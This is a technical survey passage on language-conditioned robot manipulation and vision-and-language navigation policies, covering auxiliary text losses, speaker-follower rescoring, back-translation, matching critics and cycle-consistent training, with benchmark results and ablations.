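A policy can depend on a predicted step more directly if the part that acts takes the text as input. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2022) used this design in ALFRED, with step descriptions for only 10% of the demonstrations. One model writes the next step, and a second model turns it into actions. The second model never receives the overall goal, so the goal can influence its actions only through the text. An experimenter can edit the sentence and observe what changes. The drawback is that errors in the text also reach the second model. A two-level policy that Hejna and colleagues built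 for BabyAI scored 36.8% with 50,000 demonstrations, slightly below the plain transformer. They point out that writing "red door" instead of "blue door" would probably make the whole task fail.

### Text decoders in recent manipulation policies

Since 2025, several VLAs have been trained to predict subtask descriptions without having to generate them at run time. The VLA introduced in *π0.5* (2025) normally predicts a subtask and then acts on it. When the researchers skipped this prediction at run time but kept the subtask examples in training, only the full system performed better. The model also outperformed a version trained without those examples, but that version had less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subtask-prediction loss.

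*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using such text with the same demonstrations and computing budget. The annotations contain object positions and gripper movements as well as plans and subtasks. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of LIBERO tasks, training the VLA first to write this text and then only on actions raised success by 5.4 points. Adding text prediction as an auxiliary loss alongside action prediction, the approach closest to that of Hejna and colleagues, helped less.

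The best version that wrote no text at test time was trained with the text before the action in some examples and no text in others. It reached about 90%, similar to a policy that writes out its reasoning before every action. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the text improves the features, and that attending to the text helps the policy use those features when choosing actions. On real-robot tasks, however, training on text first worked better than mixing examples with and without it.

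The content of the text matters too. In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same VLA architecture on about 5,000 hours of robot data with different losses. One version added a loss that trained the vision-language model to describe the upcoming movement in words, rather than to predict the instruction. They removed this loss before fine-tuning on the test tasks. LIBERO-Plus, one of their tests, changes LIBERO's cameras, lighting, object layout and wording, among other things. The WidowX column gives results for one of the robot arms in SimplerEnv.

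| Pretraining | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | LIBERO-Plus, changed wording | WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 68.8% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Actions only, vision-language model frozen | 74.9% | 86.6% | 54.4% |
| Actions and matching descriptions | 72.3% | 84.6% | 65.6% |
| Actions and shuffled descriptions | 65.8% | – | 47.1% |
| Actions and future image features | 72.6% | 86.2% | 74.5% |

Shuffling the descriptions so that most no longer matched their movements made the policy worse than training it without a description loss. The loss is therefore more than generic regularisation, though Xia and colleagues acknowledge that shuffled targets also give the network contradictory training. Matching descriptions improved robustness to new wording by 9.2 points, but this gain doesn't require a language target, since freezing the vision-language model and predicting future image features each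 did slightly better. Much of the benefit may come from protecting abilities that the model had before it saw robot data.

Xia and colleagues also stopped the action loss from changing the vision-language model. Success on LIBERO-Plus then fell from 72.3% to 45.8%, even with matching descriptions, while success on standard LIBERO barely changed. Features that can describe a movement are evidently not enough to carry it out under new conditions, and the action loss has to shape them too.

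*CoT-WAM* (Zhang, Zuo et al., 2026) applies the text loss to the only path from the instruction to the actions. A vision-language model reads the image and the instruction and passes eight "intent tokens" to a second network, which predicts future images and actions. In the first stage of training, the vision-language model must also write out the task from these tokens while a mask hides the image and the original instruction. In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues freeze the vision-language model and train the second network to act on the tokens.

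On LIBERO, the model has to recover the prompt it has just read, so it can copy the prompt into the tokens. Copying is useful here because it ensures that the instruction reaches the second network. But that network also sees the current image, and the text loss does not force it to act on the tokens when the image already reveals the task.

Removing the text loss lowered success from 99.00% to 98.45% on LIBERO and from 78.60% to 76.70% on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO difference is 20 failures against 31, over 2,000 trials each, which could easily be chance. Removing the loss for predicting a goal image in the first stage lowered LIBERO-Plus success more, to 73.85%.

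For longer tasks in RoboCasa365, an extension of RoboCasa, the target is the next subtask, which the policy doesn't receive as input. CoT-WAM succeeded in 20.4% of trials on multi-step tasks from its training set, compared with 0.6% for Fast-WAM, the model it builds on. But CoT-WAM also adds a vision-language model and goal images, and the ablation of the text loss covers only LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus.

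Neither benchmark is a good test of whether a policy follows its instruction. Three of the four LIBERO suites hardly require the instruction. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), success collapsed without language only on the fourth suite, Goal, where it fell to 8.8%, and the LangForce experiments showed the same pattern. LIBERO-Plus can reword an instruction without changing the task, for example by calling a moka pot a "coffee brewing device", so a policy that ignores the sentence can still succeed. OpenVLA-OFT scores 79.5% on these reworded instructions, although it almost never followed a swapped instruction on LIBERO-Object.

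A higher success rate after adding a loss does not imply that the policy uses language better. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used half of a VLA's training samples to train it to predict future image features instead of actions. Its average success rate on LIBERO was 98.15%, compared with 96.50% when all samples trained action prediction. The auxiliary target contained no words, yet the gain was three times as large as the gain from CoT-WAM's text loss.

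LIBERO-PRO comes closest of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks to testing a changed request, because some of its variations change the task. CoT-WAM averages 49.0% on it, compared with 42.4% for Fast-WAM, but these averages also include changes to objects, positions and wording. The comparison is also between two whole systems, so it does not show what the text loss contributed.

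## Speaker models that supply training data and choose routes in navigation

A navigation instruction usually describes a route, so a model called the speaker can learn to generate the instruction from the route. Training the speaker on recorded routes does not change the follower, the model that carries out instructions. In *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018) found that the speaker can still help the follower by generating instructions for new routes, which the follower then trains on, and by choosing among the routes that the follower proposes.

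They tested both on Room-to-Room (R2R), still one of the most widely used VLN benchmarks. It has 7,189 routes through scans of real buildings. Each route is about 10 metres long and has three descriptions written by people. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints, five to seven per route, and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. One validation set has new routes in the training buildings, and another has routes in 11 new buildings. Success rates below are for the new buildings unless stated otherwise.

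### The speaker-follower algorithm

The speaker assigns a probability P_S(d | r) to a description d given a route r, and the follower assigns a probability P_F(r | d) to a route given a description. Both are recurrent networks. The method has four steps:

1. Train the speaker on the human descriptions by minimising −log P_S(d | r), which is an instruction-prediction loss.
2. Sample 178,000 more routes through the training buildings and let the speaker generate a description of each.
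3. Train the follower on the human and generated pairs together for 50,000 iterations, then on the human pairs alone for another 20,000.
4. At test time, generate up to 40 candidate routes with the follower and pick the one with the highest P_S(d | r)^λ · P_F(r | d)^(1−λ), where λ = 0.95.

Steps 2 and 3 could make the visual shortcut less useful. In the earlier bedroom example, every training route turned left at the stairs. If a sampled route turns right there and its generated description mentions the right turn, the follower can no longer fit both routes from the images alone. Many such routes could be added, because R2R's training set describes only about 7% of the possible routes in its buildings. However, Fried and colleagues added routes because human descriptions were scarce, and their success rates do not separate the effect of more training data from the effect of a less useful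 shortcut.

Step 4 needs a search because there are too many routes for the speaker to score. The search repeatedly takes the partial route with the highest follower probability and extends it by every possible next action. It keeps only the best route to each combination of location and heading. It stops when it has 40 complete routes with different end states, or when no partial routes are left to extend.

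Choosing the candidate with the highest P_S(d | r) is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule and assuming that all routes are equally probable before the instruction is given. Fried and colleagues also gave the follower's score a small weight, but found that the speaker's score alone worked nearly as well.

### How the speaker overturns a choice

One R2R instruction directs the agent to pass a hall table, enter a bedroom and turn left at a table clock. On its own, the follower entered the left of two bedrooms, which has no clock. With the speaker's help, it entered the right one and found the clock. The paper doesn't give the probabilities for this case, so the numbers below are invented.

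| Candidate route | P_F(r \| d) | P_S(d \| r) | Combined score, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bedroom, no clock | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
| Right bedroom, clock in view | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |

The follower gives the left bedroom three times the probability of the right one. The speaker's probability for the description is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose the words other than "clock" contribute a factor of 0.005 on both routes, while "clock" has a probability of 0.02 on the left route and 0.4 on the right. The speaker then favours the right bedroom by a factor of 20, and the combined score by a factor of 16.

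With λ this high, the follower has almost no influence on the final choice. To keep the left bedroom in first place, the follower would have to favour that route by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁴ instead of 3. It mainly contributes the list of candidates, since the speaker can't pick a route that isn't on it.

### What each part contributed

Fried and colleagues also changed what the agent sees and does. The original agent looked straight ahead and turned in steps of 30 degrees. In their panoramic action space, it sees all around and chooses directly among the neighbouring viewpoints. They tested every combination of the three changes:

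| Generated data | Speaker rescoring | Panoramic space | Success, training buildings | Success, new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | 40.3% | 19.9% |
| Yes | – | – | 46.8% | 24.6% |
| – | Yes | – | 51.5% | 34.5% |
| – | – | Yes | 52.1% | 31.2% |
| Yes | Yes | – | 57.2% | 39.3% |
| Yes | – | Yes | 66.4% | 35.5% |
| – | Yes | Yes | 63.3% | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70.1% | 54.6% |

In new buildings, generated data adds about 4 to 5 points in every combination, and speaker rescoring adds about 15 to 19. The rescoring gain also includes any effect of search, because the agent without rescoring takes the most probable action at each step instead of searching.

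A further test separates the effect of search from that of the speaker. With generated data but no panoramic space, searching and then choosing the route with the highest follower probability raised success from 24.6% to 30.5%, a gain of 5.9 points. Using the speaker to choose the route added another 8.8 points, for 39.3%. In the full system, success rose from 35.5% to 43.7% with search and to 54.6% with the speaker. Five candidate routes were enough for most of this gain, giving 50.3%.

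### The cost of looking ahead

The speaker can score a candidate route only if the agent knows what lies along it, and in a building it has never visited, the agent has to walk there to find out. The rules of the R2R challenge required entrants to record all of this movement. For their entry, Fried and colleagues had the agent walk each partial route, backtrack to where the next one branched off and then return to the chosen goal. The average path was 1,257 metres, while the selected routes alone average 11.6 metres on the test set. At half a metre per second, a robot would need about 42 minutes per instruction for the full path, compared with 23 seconds for the selected route.

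The success rate on the challenge was 53.5% either way because the agent ends in the same place. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which counts each success in proportion to how direct the path was, fell to 0.01. Without search or rescoring, the agent walked 14.8 metres on average and succeeded in 35.1% of trials. Rescoring is therefore practical mainly for a robot that already has images of the building in memory and can search them without moving.

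### Back-translation needs more buildings

Machine translation researchers had already generated training data in a similar way, called back-translation. They translate sentences from the target language back into the source language and train the forward translator on the resulting pairs. In navigation, the route takes the place of the target sentence and the speaker is the backward translator.

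Tan, Yu and Bansal (2019), in *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments*, argued that this method was limited mainly by the number of buildings rather than descriptions. They predicted from the follower's learning curve that, even with human descriptions of all 190,000 possible routes in the training buildings, the follower would succeed in only about 52% of attempts in new buildings.

Environmental dropout makes an existing building look like a new one. An image network represents each view as a list of features, and the method sets a random selection of them to zero, using the same selection for every view in the building. The effect is much like taking away all the chairs. The speaker then describes routes through the altered building, and the follower trains on those routes and descriptions with the same features missing.

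Before back-translation, the follower succeeded in 46.5% of trials. Ordinary back-translation raised this to 48.2%, and environmental dropout raised it to 52.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives 46.5% for ordinary back-translation, so its small gain is uncertain. Dropping features independently in each view gave only 48.4%. Using different masks for the speaker and the follower gave 49.0%, so much of the benefit depends on the description matching what the follower sees.

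The gain was much larger when the speaker labelled routes in the evaluation buildings. Success rose to 61.9% with ordinary back-translation and 64.5% with dropout, without any human descriptions from those buildings. A household robot could use this method because it stays in one home and can explore it first. It is unclear from the success rate whether the follower became better at connecting words to the buildings' rooms or just learned the layouts and usual routes.

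### Training the speaker on the follower's progress

In both of these methods, the speaker stays fixed while the follower learns, even if the speaker's descriptions are unhelpful. *FOAM* (Dou and Peng, 2022) also updates the speaker, based on how much its descriptions help the follower with human instructions. The speaker describes a batch of sampled routes, and the follower takes one training step on the described routes. *FOAM* then computes the follower's loss on human examples and the gradient of that loss.

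If the gradients from the generated and the human examples point in similar directions, training on the generated description also helps with human instructions. The cosine similarity between the two gradients serves as a reward for the speaker, which becomes more likely to generate descriptions that helped. This is a form of the score-function estimator from the section on gradients, but here it changes the speaker's weights. (The next section covers the opposite case, in which a speaker's loss or reward changes the follower.)

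A second term trains the speaker to generate descriptions from which the follower can recover the route. On its own, this term could favour a code that only this follower can interpret, much like the arbitrary pairings of instructions and movements discussed earlier. The term based on human examples and the speaker's initial training on human descriptions both discourage such a code.

On the R2R test set, FOAM succeeded in 62.2% of trials, compared with 60.0% for environmental dropout with the same image encoder. Removing either term reduced success on the validation set by about one point. These differences are small and come from single training runs. On Room-across-Room (RxR), a benchmark with longer instructions in three languages, both methods scored 41.2% on the test set. Dou and Peng suggest that long instructions make it hard to train a good speaker.

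### People struggle to follow the generated instructions

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, asked people to follow the generated instructions in the simulator. Across 11,886 attempts, 37 people received instructions from several sources, including the speakers of Fried and colleagues and of Tan and colleagues. In new buildings, they reached the goal in 35.8% of attempts with the first speaker and 42.3% with the second. Zhao and colleagues tested human instructions only in the buildings used for training, so the fair comparison is there:

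| Source of the instruction | People's success, training buildings |
|---|---|
| Speaker of Fried and colleagues | 42.3% |
| Speaker of Tan and colleagues | 47.7% |
| Fixed templates with correct object labels | 43.6% |
| Human, with objects swapped | 51.3% |
| Human, with directions swapped | 58.9% |
| Human, with phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| Human | 75.1% |

Human instructions with deliberate errors were still more useful than anything the speaker models generated. Length may explain part of the gap, since the new human instructions averaged 54 words and the speakers' instructions 22 to 25. But the template instructions averaged 71 words and did no better than the speakers', so length alone doesn't make an instruction easy to follow.

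Even generated instructions too poor to lead a person to the goal can help train a follower. If they mention a sofa more often on routes that pass one, the follower can learn something from them, and the final training on human descriptions can correct some of the errors. Rescoring requires even less of the speaker, which doesn't have to generate any text and only has to give a human instruction a higher probability on the right route than on the other candidates.

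The usual automatic scores are a poor substitute for human trials. Zhao and colleagues found that BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human reference, and three similar measures were ineffective for judging navigation instructions, so a speaker with a higher BLEU score may be no better at describing routes. For comparing whole systems, they recommend SPICE, another automatic comparison with reference texts.

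### Generated instructions since 2024

Newer speakers build on pretrained language models and much larger collections of buildings, but scale alone hasn't solved the problem of instruction quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, trained the same kind of follower on different datasets. The follower trained on R2R's 14,000 human instructions succeeded in 65.9% of trials. The one trained on 4.9 million generated instructions from ScaleVLN, which covers 13 times as many buildings, succeeded in 63.9% and took less direct routes. The generated instructions used only 172 different words, compared with 3,063 in R2R.

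Wang and colleagues improve the instructions by using the follower as a filter. A speaker describes about three million routes, and a follower trains on the descriptions and tries to retrace each route from its description. If it retraces a route closely, the route and its description stay in the dataset. The best pairs also train the next speaker, which writes new descriptions for the rest. After three rounds, the follower reached an SPL of 78% on the R2R test set, compared with 70% for the previous best method and 76% for people.

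The filter is weak when the scene reveals the route. If a corridor has only one way forward and an obvious place to stop, the follower may retrace the route whatever the description says, so a useless description can pass. A stricter test would check whether the follower takes different routes from the same starting point when given different descriptions.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, generate instructions for the follower's own routes, including its mistakes. During training, the follower often leaves the route in its instruction I, and an expert supplies the correct action a* at each point. A pretrained vision-language model then looks at the images from the actual route and writes a new instruction I′ that fits it. The follower trains on both:

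L = −Σ log π(a* | v, I) − w Σ log π(a | v, I′)

Here a is the action the follower took, and w is a weight that falls when the new instruction matches the images poorly. Kim and colleagues want to use exploration that would otherwise have no matching instruction. The loss also directly addresses the visual shortcut, because wherever the follower went wrong, a differs from a*, and the same view appears with two instructions that require different actions.

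In R2R-CE, a version of R2R, the agent moves in small steps through continuous space instead of jumping between viewpoints. The method raised success in new buildings on R2R-CE from 57.2% to 62.6%. Success reached only 58.6% when all new instructions had a fixed weight of 1, so reducing the influence of bad descriptions matters. The gain on the continuous version of RxR was only about one point.

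Other recent work changes how the instructions are made. *NavComposer* (2025) composes them from separately recognised actions, scenes and objects, so it can describe navigation videos without further training. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) also records which part of an instruction matches which part of the route. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) still counts the older dataset generated with Tan and colleagues' method as standard training data, and lists only data beyond it as extra.

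On the original R2R, scores are now close to human performance. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the best success rates in simulated new buildings above 85%, while people reach 86% on the R2R test set. Individual systems from 2026 often score lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports 78% on the validation set, and *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) reports 77%.

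R2R-CE is harder, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose VLA, reports 57.5% on it. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in 26 of 50 episodes without any navigation training, but 50 episodes are too few for a close comparison. Real buildings are harder still. In the survey's own robot trials, one system that used only a colour camera fell from 61% in simulation to 22%.

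### Choosing each action by Bayes' rule

Kurita and Cho (2020), in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule*, removed the need to search by using a speaker to choose every single step. Their model estimates the probability of the whole instruction ℓ given one possible next action a and the history h of observations and actions. If all actions are equally probable before the instruction arrives, Bayes' rule gives the policy

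π(a | h, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, h) / Σ p(ℓ | a′, h)

where the sum runs over all actions available at that point. The agent takes the action under which the instruction is most probable. It doesn't have to visit the places it decides against.

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this fraction, so it has two terms. The first rewards a high probability for the instruction given the demonstrated action, and the second penalises a high probability given any action. Kurita and Cho warn that with the first term alone, the model may learn to predict the instruction from the scene and ignore the action. Together, the two terms are the behaviour-cloning loss for this policy, which differs from other behaviour-cloned policies in how the network computes its action probabilities.

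In new buildings, Kurita and Cho's policy succeeded in 43.4% of trials, compared with 38.0% for a follower that predicts actions directly from the same kind of input. Adding the generated data from Fried and colleagues raised these rates to 47.6% and 43.1%. In the training buildings, without generated data, the follower did better, at 51.9% against 48.1%. Kurita and Cho take this as a sign that the follower overfits to buildings it has seen.

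The formula also lets researchers measure which words affect each decision. A word influences the choice only if its probability differs between actions, as when "left" is much more probable given one action than given the others. In one trial, "left" became influential when the agent reached the middle of a large room and had to turn. These probabilities are better evidence of language use than an attention map because they directly determine the action.

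Even so, Bayes' rule doesn't rule out the visual shortcut. Suppose the agent at the stairs could receive either of two instructions, but every demonstration there turned left. The model can give each instruction a probability of 0.5 after a left turn and 0.001 after a right turn, and assign the remaining probability after a right turn to sentences that nobody uses. The policy then turns left with a probability of 0.998 whichever instruction it receives, even though it computes the instruction's probability at every step.

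### Rescoring does not change the follower

The gain from rescoring is even weaker evidence of what happens inside the follower. In Fried and colleagues' full system, the speaker's ranking raised the success rate by about 11 points without changing the follower's weights. Dou and Peng also kept their follower and replaced only the speaker that ranked its routes, and success rose from 70.6% to 72.1%.

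A follower could ignore the instruction and still be part of a system that carries it out. Suppose the follower always proposes the same 40 plausible routes from a given starting point. The speaker then picks the route to the bedroom with the clock when the instruction mentions a clock, and the route to the bathroom when it mentions a bathtub. The system would pass a test with swapped instructions, although no state in the follower would represent the task and overwriting the follower's state could not redirect the robot.

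The real follower probably uses the instruction to some extent. Without search or rescoring, it succeeds in 35.5% of trials, compared with 16.3% for an agent that walks in a random direction, although knowing what routes usually look like could account for part of the difference. Rescoring relies on the speaker's link from routes to instructions, which the search applies to the candidate routes, so higher success from rescoring is not evidence of a goal variable in the follower. Training on generated data, by contrast, changes the follower's weights. It could help a goal variable form if the data adds conflicting routes from the same place, but success rates on R2R don't show whether this happens.

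## Training the follower through a speaker

Rescoring leaves the follower's weights unchanged. A speaker can improve the follower itself only if the speaker's loss or its score for a route is used to update those weights. *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) builds a speaker into the follower for this purpose. Its system, AuxRN, has a decoder that takes the follower's internal features along a demonstrated route and predicts the words of the instruction, a task the paper calls trajectory retelling.

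### Retelling a demonstrated route

At each viewpoint, AuxRN's follower takes a weighted average of the 36 images around it and adds the result to a running visual memory of the route. The memory determines which words of the instruction get the most weight, and the weighted words determine the next viewpoint. The decoder reads only the visual memory. For each word w_i, it selects a mixture m_i of the memory's states along the route, and the loss for an instruction of n words is

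L = −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | m_i)

The memory already contains traces of the instruction, because the weighted words at one viewpoint influence how the follower weights the images at the next. If the instruction mentions a sofa, the follower can give more weight to images of the sofa, which makes "sofa" easier to decode. This is a much narrower channel than a direct copy of the text. In new buildings, the decoder got only 26% of the words right, whereas a copied sentence should give close to 100%. The decoder even had some help, since it uses the instruction's words to select m_i. (As printed, the formula for this selection includes the very word that the decoder has to predict. Normally it would include only the earlier words.)

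The loss trains the visual memory and everything that feeds into it, including the weighting of the words, but not the last layer, which picks the next viewpoint.

AuxRN's follower learns by imitation on demonstrated routes and by reinforcement learning on routes it samples itself. Zhu and colleagues switch retelling off during reinforcement learning because the sampled routes can stray far from the demonstration. If the instruction leads to the kitchen and the follower wanders into a bathroom, retelling would train the network to associate bathroom views with the word "kitchen". The retelling loss can therefore improve the follower's features, but it is never used to evaluate the routes the follower samples.

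AuxRN has three other auxiliary tasks: estimating how much of the route is complete, deciding whether an instruction matches the route, and predicting the angle of the next turn. The results below are for new buildings in R2R. The baseline is Tan and colleagues' follower without back-translation.

| Auxiliary tasks | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| Retelling | 49.3% | 45.2% |
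| Progress | 48.6% | 44.7% |
| Matching | 48.0% | 44.1% |
| Turning angle | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| All four | 50.6% | 45.7% |

Retelling alone raises success by 2.9 points, the most of any single task. The four tasks' separate gains add up to 8.2 points, but using all four together gains only 4.2, so much of their benefit must overlap. No run uses only the other three tasks, so it is unclear how much retelling adds to them. Predicting the turning angle involves no words, yet it achieves about half the gain of retelling. Even the matching task may teach little about images, because both of its inputs are averages of word features and the classifier could compare text with text.

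In one variant, the decoder shared the follower's language features. Its word accuracy in new buildings rose from 26% to 38%, but navigation success fell from 49.3% to 48.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this variant overfits to the retelling task. The drop is small, but it fits what Hejna and colleagues found in BabyAI, where the decoder's accuracy also predicted the policy's behaviour poorly.

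### One network as both speaker and follower

A more recent design removes the instruction from the decoder's input altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aux-Think*, fine-tune a vision-language model with eight billion parameters on R2R-CE and use the prompt to switch it between three tasks. With one prompt, the model receives the instruction and the images so far and outputs the next actions. With another, it receives the same input and writes an explanation of the next step. With a third, it receives only the images from a whole demonstrated route, o_0 to o_T, and has to recover the instruction:

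L_ins = −log π(ℓ | o_0, …, o_T)

In the recovery task, the model can't copy the instruction because it doesn't receive it. The loss is the ordinary training loss of a speaker, except that the speaker and the follower are now the same network. Any benefit for navigation has to come from the shared weights, since the loss doesn't require the action task to use what the model learns from the recovery task.

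Without the auxiliary tasks, the model succeeded in 35.1% of trials in new buildings. Training on explanations raised this to 41.3%, adding instruction recovery raised it to 44.2%, and also predicting three actions at once raised it to 46.0%. The paper does not test instruction recovery alone, so its separate effect could be quite different from the 2.9 points it added on top of the explanations. Predicting three actions at once, for example, added 6.3 points to the plain model but only 1.8 to the model that already had both text tasks.

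At run time, Aux-Think outputs actions without writing any text. A version that wrote an explanation before each action succeeded in only 11.4% of trials, and one that wrote it afterwards succeeded in 29.0%. In manipulation, though, Chen and colleagues got good results from a policy that writes out its reasoning before every action. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure in navigation to training explanations that come only from correct routes. Once the follower makes a mistake, it faces a situation the explanations never covered, and its text becomes unreliable. Instruction recovery in Aux-Think has the same limitation, since it also trains only on demonstrated routes.

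### Rewarding routes that match their instructions

*Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents RCM, a method that uses a speaker to evaluate the follower's own routes, including its mistakes. RCM addresses a weakness of rewards based only on reaching the goal. A follower that carries out the whole instruction but stops slightly too early gets no success reward, while one that wanders to the right place by chance gets the full reward.

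RCM first trains a speaker on human instructions and their demonstrated routes, then freezes it. The frozen speaker, called the matching critic, reads a route τ that the follower has taken and computes the probability of the original instruction:

R_intr = p(ℓ | τ)

RCM normalises this value by the length of the instruction, because the raw probability of a long sentence would always be tiny. The follower, which has already learned from demonstrations, then continues training with a combined reward for each action:

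A_t = R_extr + δ R_intr, with δ = 2

R_extr measures how much closer to the goal the follower gets from step t onwards and adds 1 if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. The gradient of the loss is −A_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t), where s_t is the follower's state. This is the score-function estimator from earlier, with the critic's score included in the reward.

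With δ = 2, a score of 0.5 contributes as much as the success bonus. Every action on the route, including the wrong ones, gets the same contribution. In one example, the follower takes the right route but stops 5.5 metres from the goal. The critic gives this failure a score of 0.54, while a successful route for another instruction gets 0.53. The two scores are not strictly comparable because some instructions are easier to predict than others, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the follower reached the goal. Badly wrong routes do score lower, such as one that missed its goal by 19.6 metres and got 0.17.

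Without the critic's reward, success in new buildings fell from 42.5% to 40.6%, while success in the training buildings hardly changed (67.4% to 67.6%). Also removing the distance and success rewards, which left only imitation, lowered success in new buildings to 37.7%. The critic therefore contributed 1.9 of the 4.8 points that reinforcement learning added, or about 45 of the 2,349 test instructions. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tried training with the critic's reward alone, but found it unstable.

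Zhu and colleagues compared this kind of reward with retelling in their own follower. The reward raised success from 46.4% to only 46.7% in new buildings and lowered it from 58.6% to 55.7% in the training buildings. These results cast some doubt on how far RCM's gain carries over to other followers.

The critic was much more useful when the follower could explore new buildings before the test. For each instruction, the follower tries ten routes without knowing where the goal is, then trains to imitate the one the critic scores highest. Success in new buildings rose from 42.5% to 61.3%, and the average route length fell from 14.8 metres to 9.1. Unlike rescoring, this training changes the follower's weights, so the follower no longer needs the critic at test time.

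As with Tan and colleagues' training in the evaluation buildings, the follower may simply have learned the layouts. It also apparently trains on the same instructions it is tested on, so it might memorise which route goes with which sentence. Separating these effects from better use of the instruction would require testing with new instructions in the explored buildings.

### Training the speaker and follower in a loop

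In RCM, the critic stays the same however much the follower learns. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Cycle-Consistent Learning for Instruction Following and Generation in Vision-Language Navigation*, train both models together. Their method, CCC, uses two cycles. In the instruction cycle, the follower turns an instruction ℓ into a route r, and the speaker has to recover ℓ from r. In the route cycle, the speaker turns a route into a description d, and the follower has to retrace the route from d. With P_S and P_F as before, the losses are

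L_instruction = −log Σ_r P_F(r | ℓ) P_S(ℓ | r)

L_route = −log Σ_d P_S(d | r) P_F(r | d)

The sums run over all possible routes and descriptions, which are too many to enumerate, so CCC samples one route or description at a time and minimises an upper bound on each loss.

The two cycles train the follower in different ways. In the instruction cycle, its gradient is

−(log P_S(ℓ | r) − b) ∇log P_F(r | ℓ)

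where b is the average of earlier values of log P_S(ℓ | r). The speaker's log-probability acts as a reward, much as in RCM, and subtracting b reduces the noise. In the route cycle, the follower's gradient is −∇log P_F(r | d), which is ordinary imitation on a generated description. This amounts to back-translation with a speaker that keeps learning. The speaker in turn gets a reward when the follower retraces the route, an idea that also appears in FOAM.

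The route cycle needs no human description, so CCC can also apply it to randomly sampled routes. CCC also trains on altered buildings, in which a third network replaces parts of the scene with features from another building. This network is meant to preserve whatever the instruction depends on, so that the original instruction and route still fit.

The ablation uses the follower of Fried and colleagues in new R2R buildings:

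| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Speaker and follower separately | 29.9% |
| Instruction cycle | 28.6% |
| Route cycle | 33.2% |
| Both cycles | 35.1% |
| Both cycles and additional routes without descriptions | 37.7% |
| Altered buildings without the cycles | 41.7% |
| Everything | 43.5% |

The instruction cycle is the only part of CCC that rewards the follower's actions according to how well the instruction can be recovered from them. It lowered success by 1.3 points when used alone and raised it by 1.9 points when added to the route cycle. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that it mainly helped the speaker. Most of CCC's gain probably comes from the altered buildings, which raised success by 11.8 points without either cycle.

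Altered buildings could weaken some visual shortcuts. If a follower has learned to turn left whenever it sees a particular painting, replacing the painting makes that rule less useful. But CCC changes the scene while keeping the same instruction and route, so it never adds a second task in the same scene.

### When the two models agree on a private code

Once the speaker and follower learn together, they can recover each other's inputs without using words in their ordinary sense. Suppose the follower always goes to the table, but first takes one step towards the window whenever the instruction mentions the sofa. The speaker can learn that this step means "sofa" and recover the instruction perfectly. In the route cycle, the speaker could write "sofa" for every left turn, and the follower could learn to turn left when it reads "sofa". Both models would have a low loss, but the robot would not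 go to the sofa when a person asked it to.

Something similar has happened with images. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. Two networks translate in opposite directions, and a cycle loss requires that translating a photograph into a map and back returns the original. This should be hard, because a map normally leaves out much of what the photograph shows. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) found that the first network encoded information about the photograph in the map as a nearly invisible high-frequency pattern, which only the second network could decode to reconstruct the photograph.

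How much information a route can hide depends on what the follower controls. An R2R route with six steps and four choices at each step can carry at most 12 bits, which is far too few to encode every word of a typical 29-word instruction. A robot arm that outputs seven numbers at each of 200 steps could carry 1,400 bits by hiding one bit in a tiny change to each number, without visibly changing the movement. CycleGAN's result is therefore probably more worrying for manipulation than for navigation between fixed viewpoints.

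The words can also change meaning, even if the speaker starts with good language. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained agents to produce natural language and then rewarded them only for success at a shared translation task. The agents' messages moved away from ordinary language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) includes a simpler game in which one model describes an object and another reconstructs it. After joint training, the second model could sometimes reconstruct the object correctly from a wrong description.

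One remedy is to freeze the speaker, as RCM does, so that training the follower can't change what "sofa" means to the speaker. The follower may still find routes that the speaker scores too highly, but ordinary RCM training also rewards it for getting closer to the real goal. When the follower explores new buildings, it doesn't get this distance reward, and it learns to imitate routes that the speaker has scored too highly.

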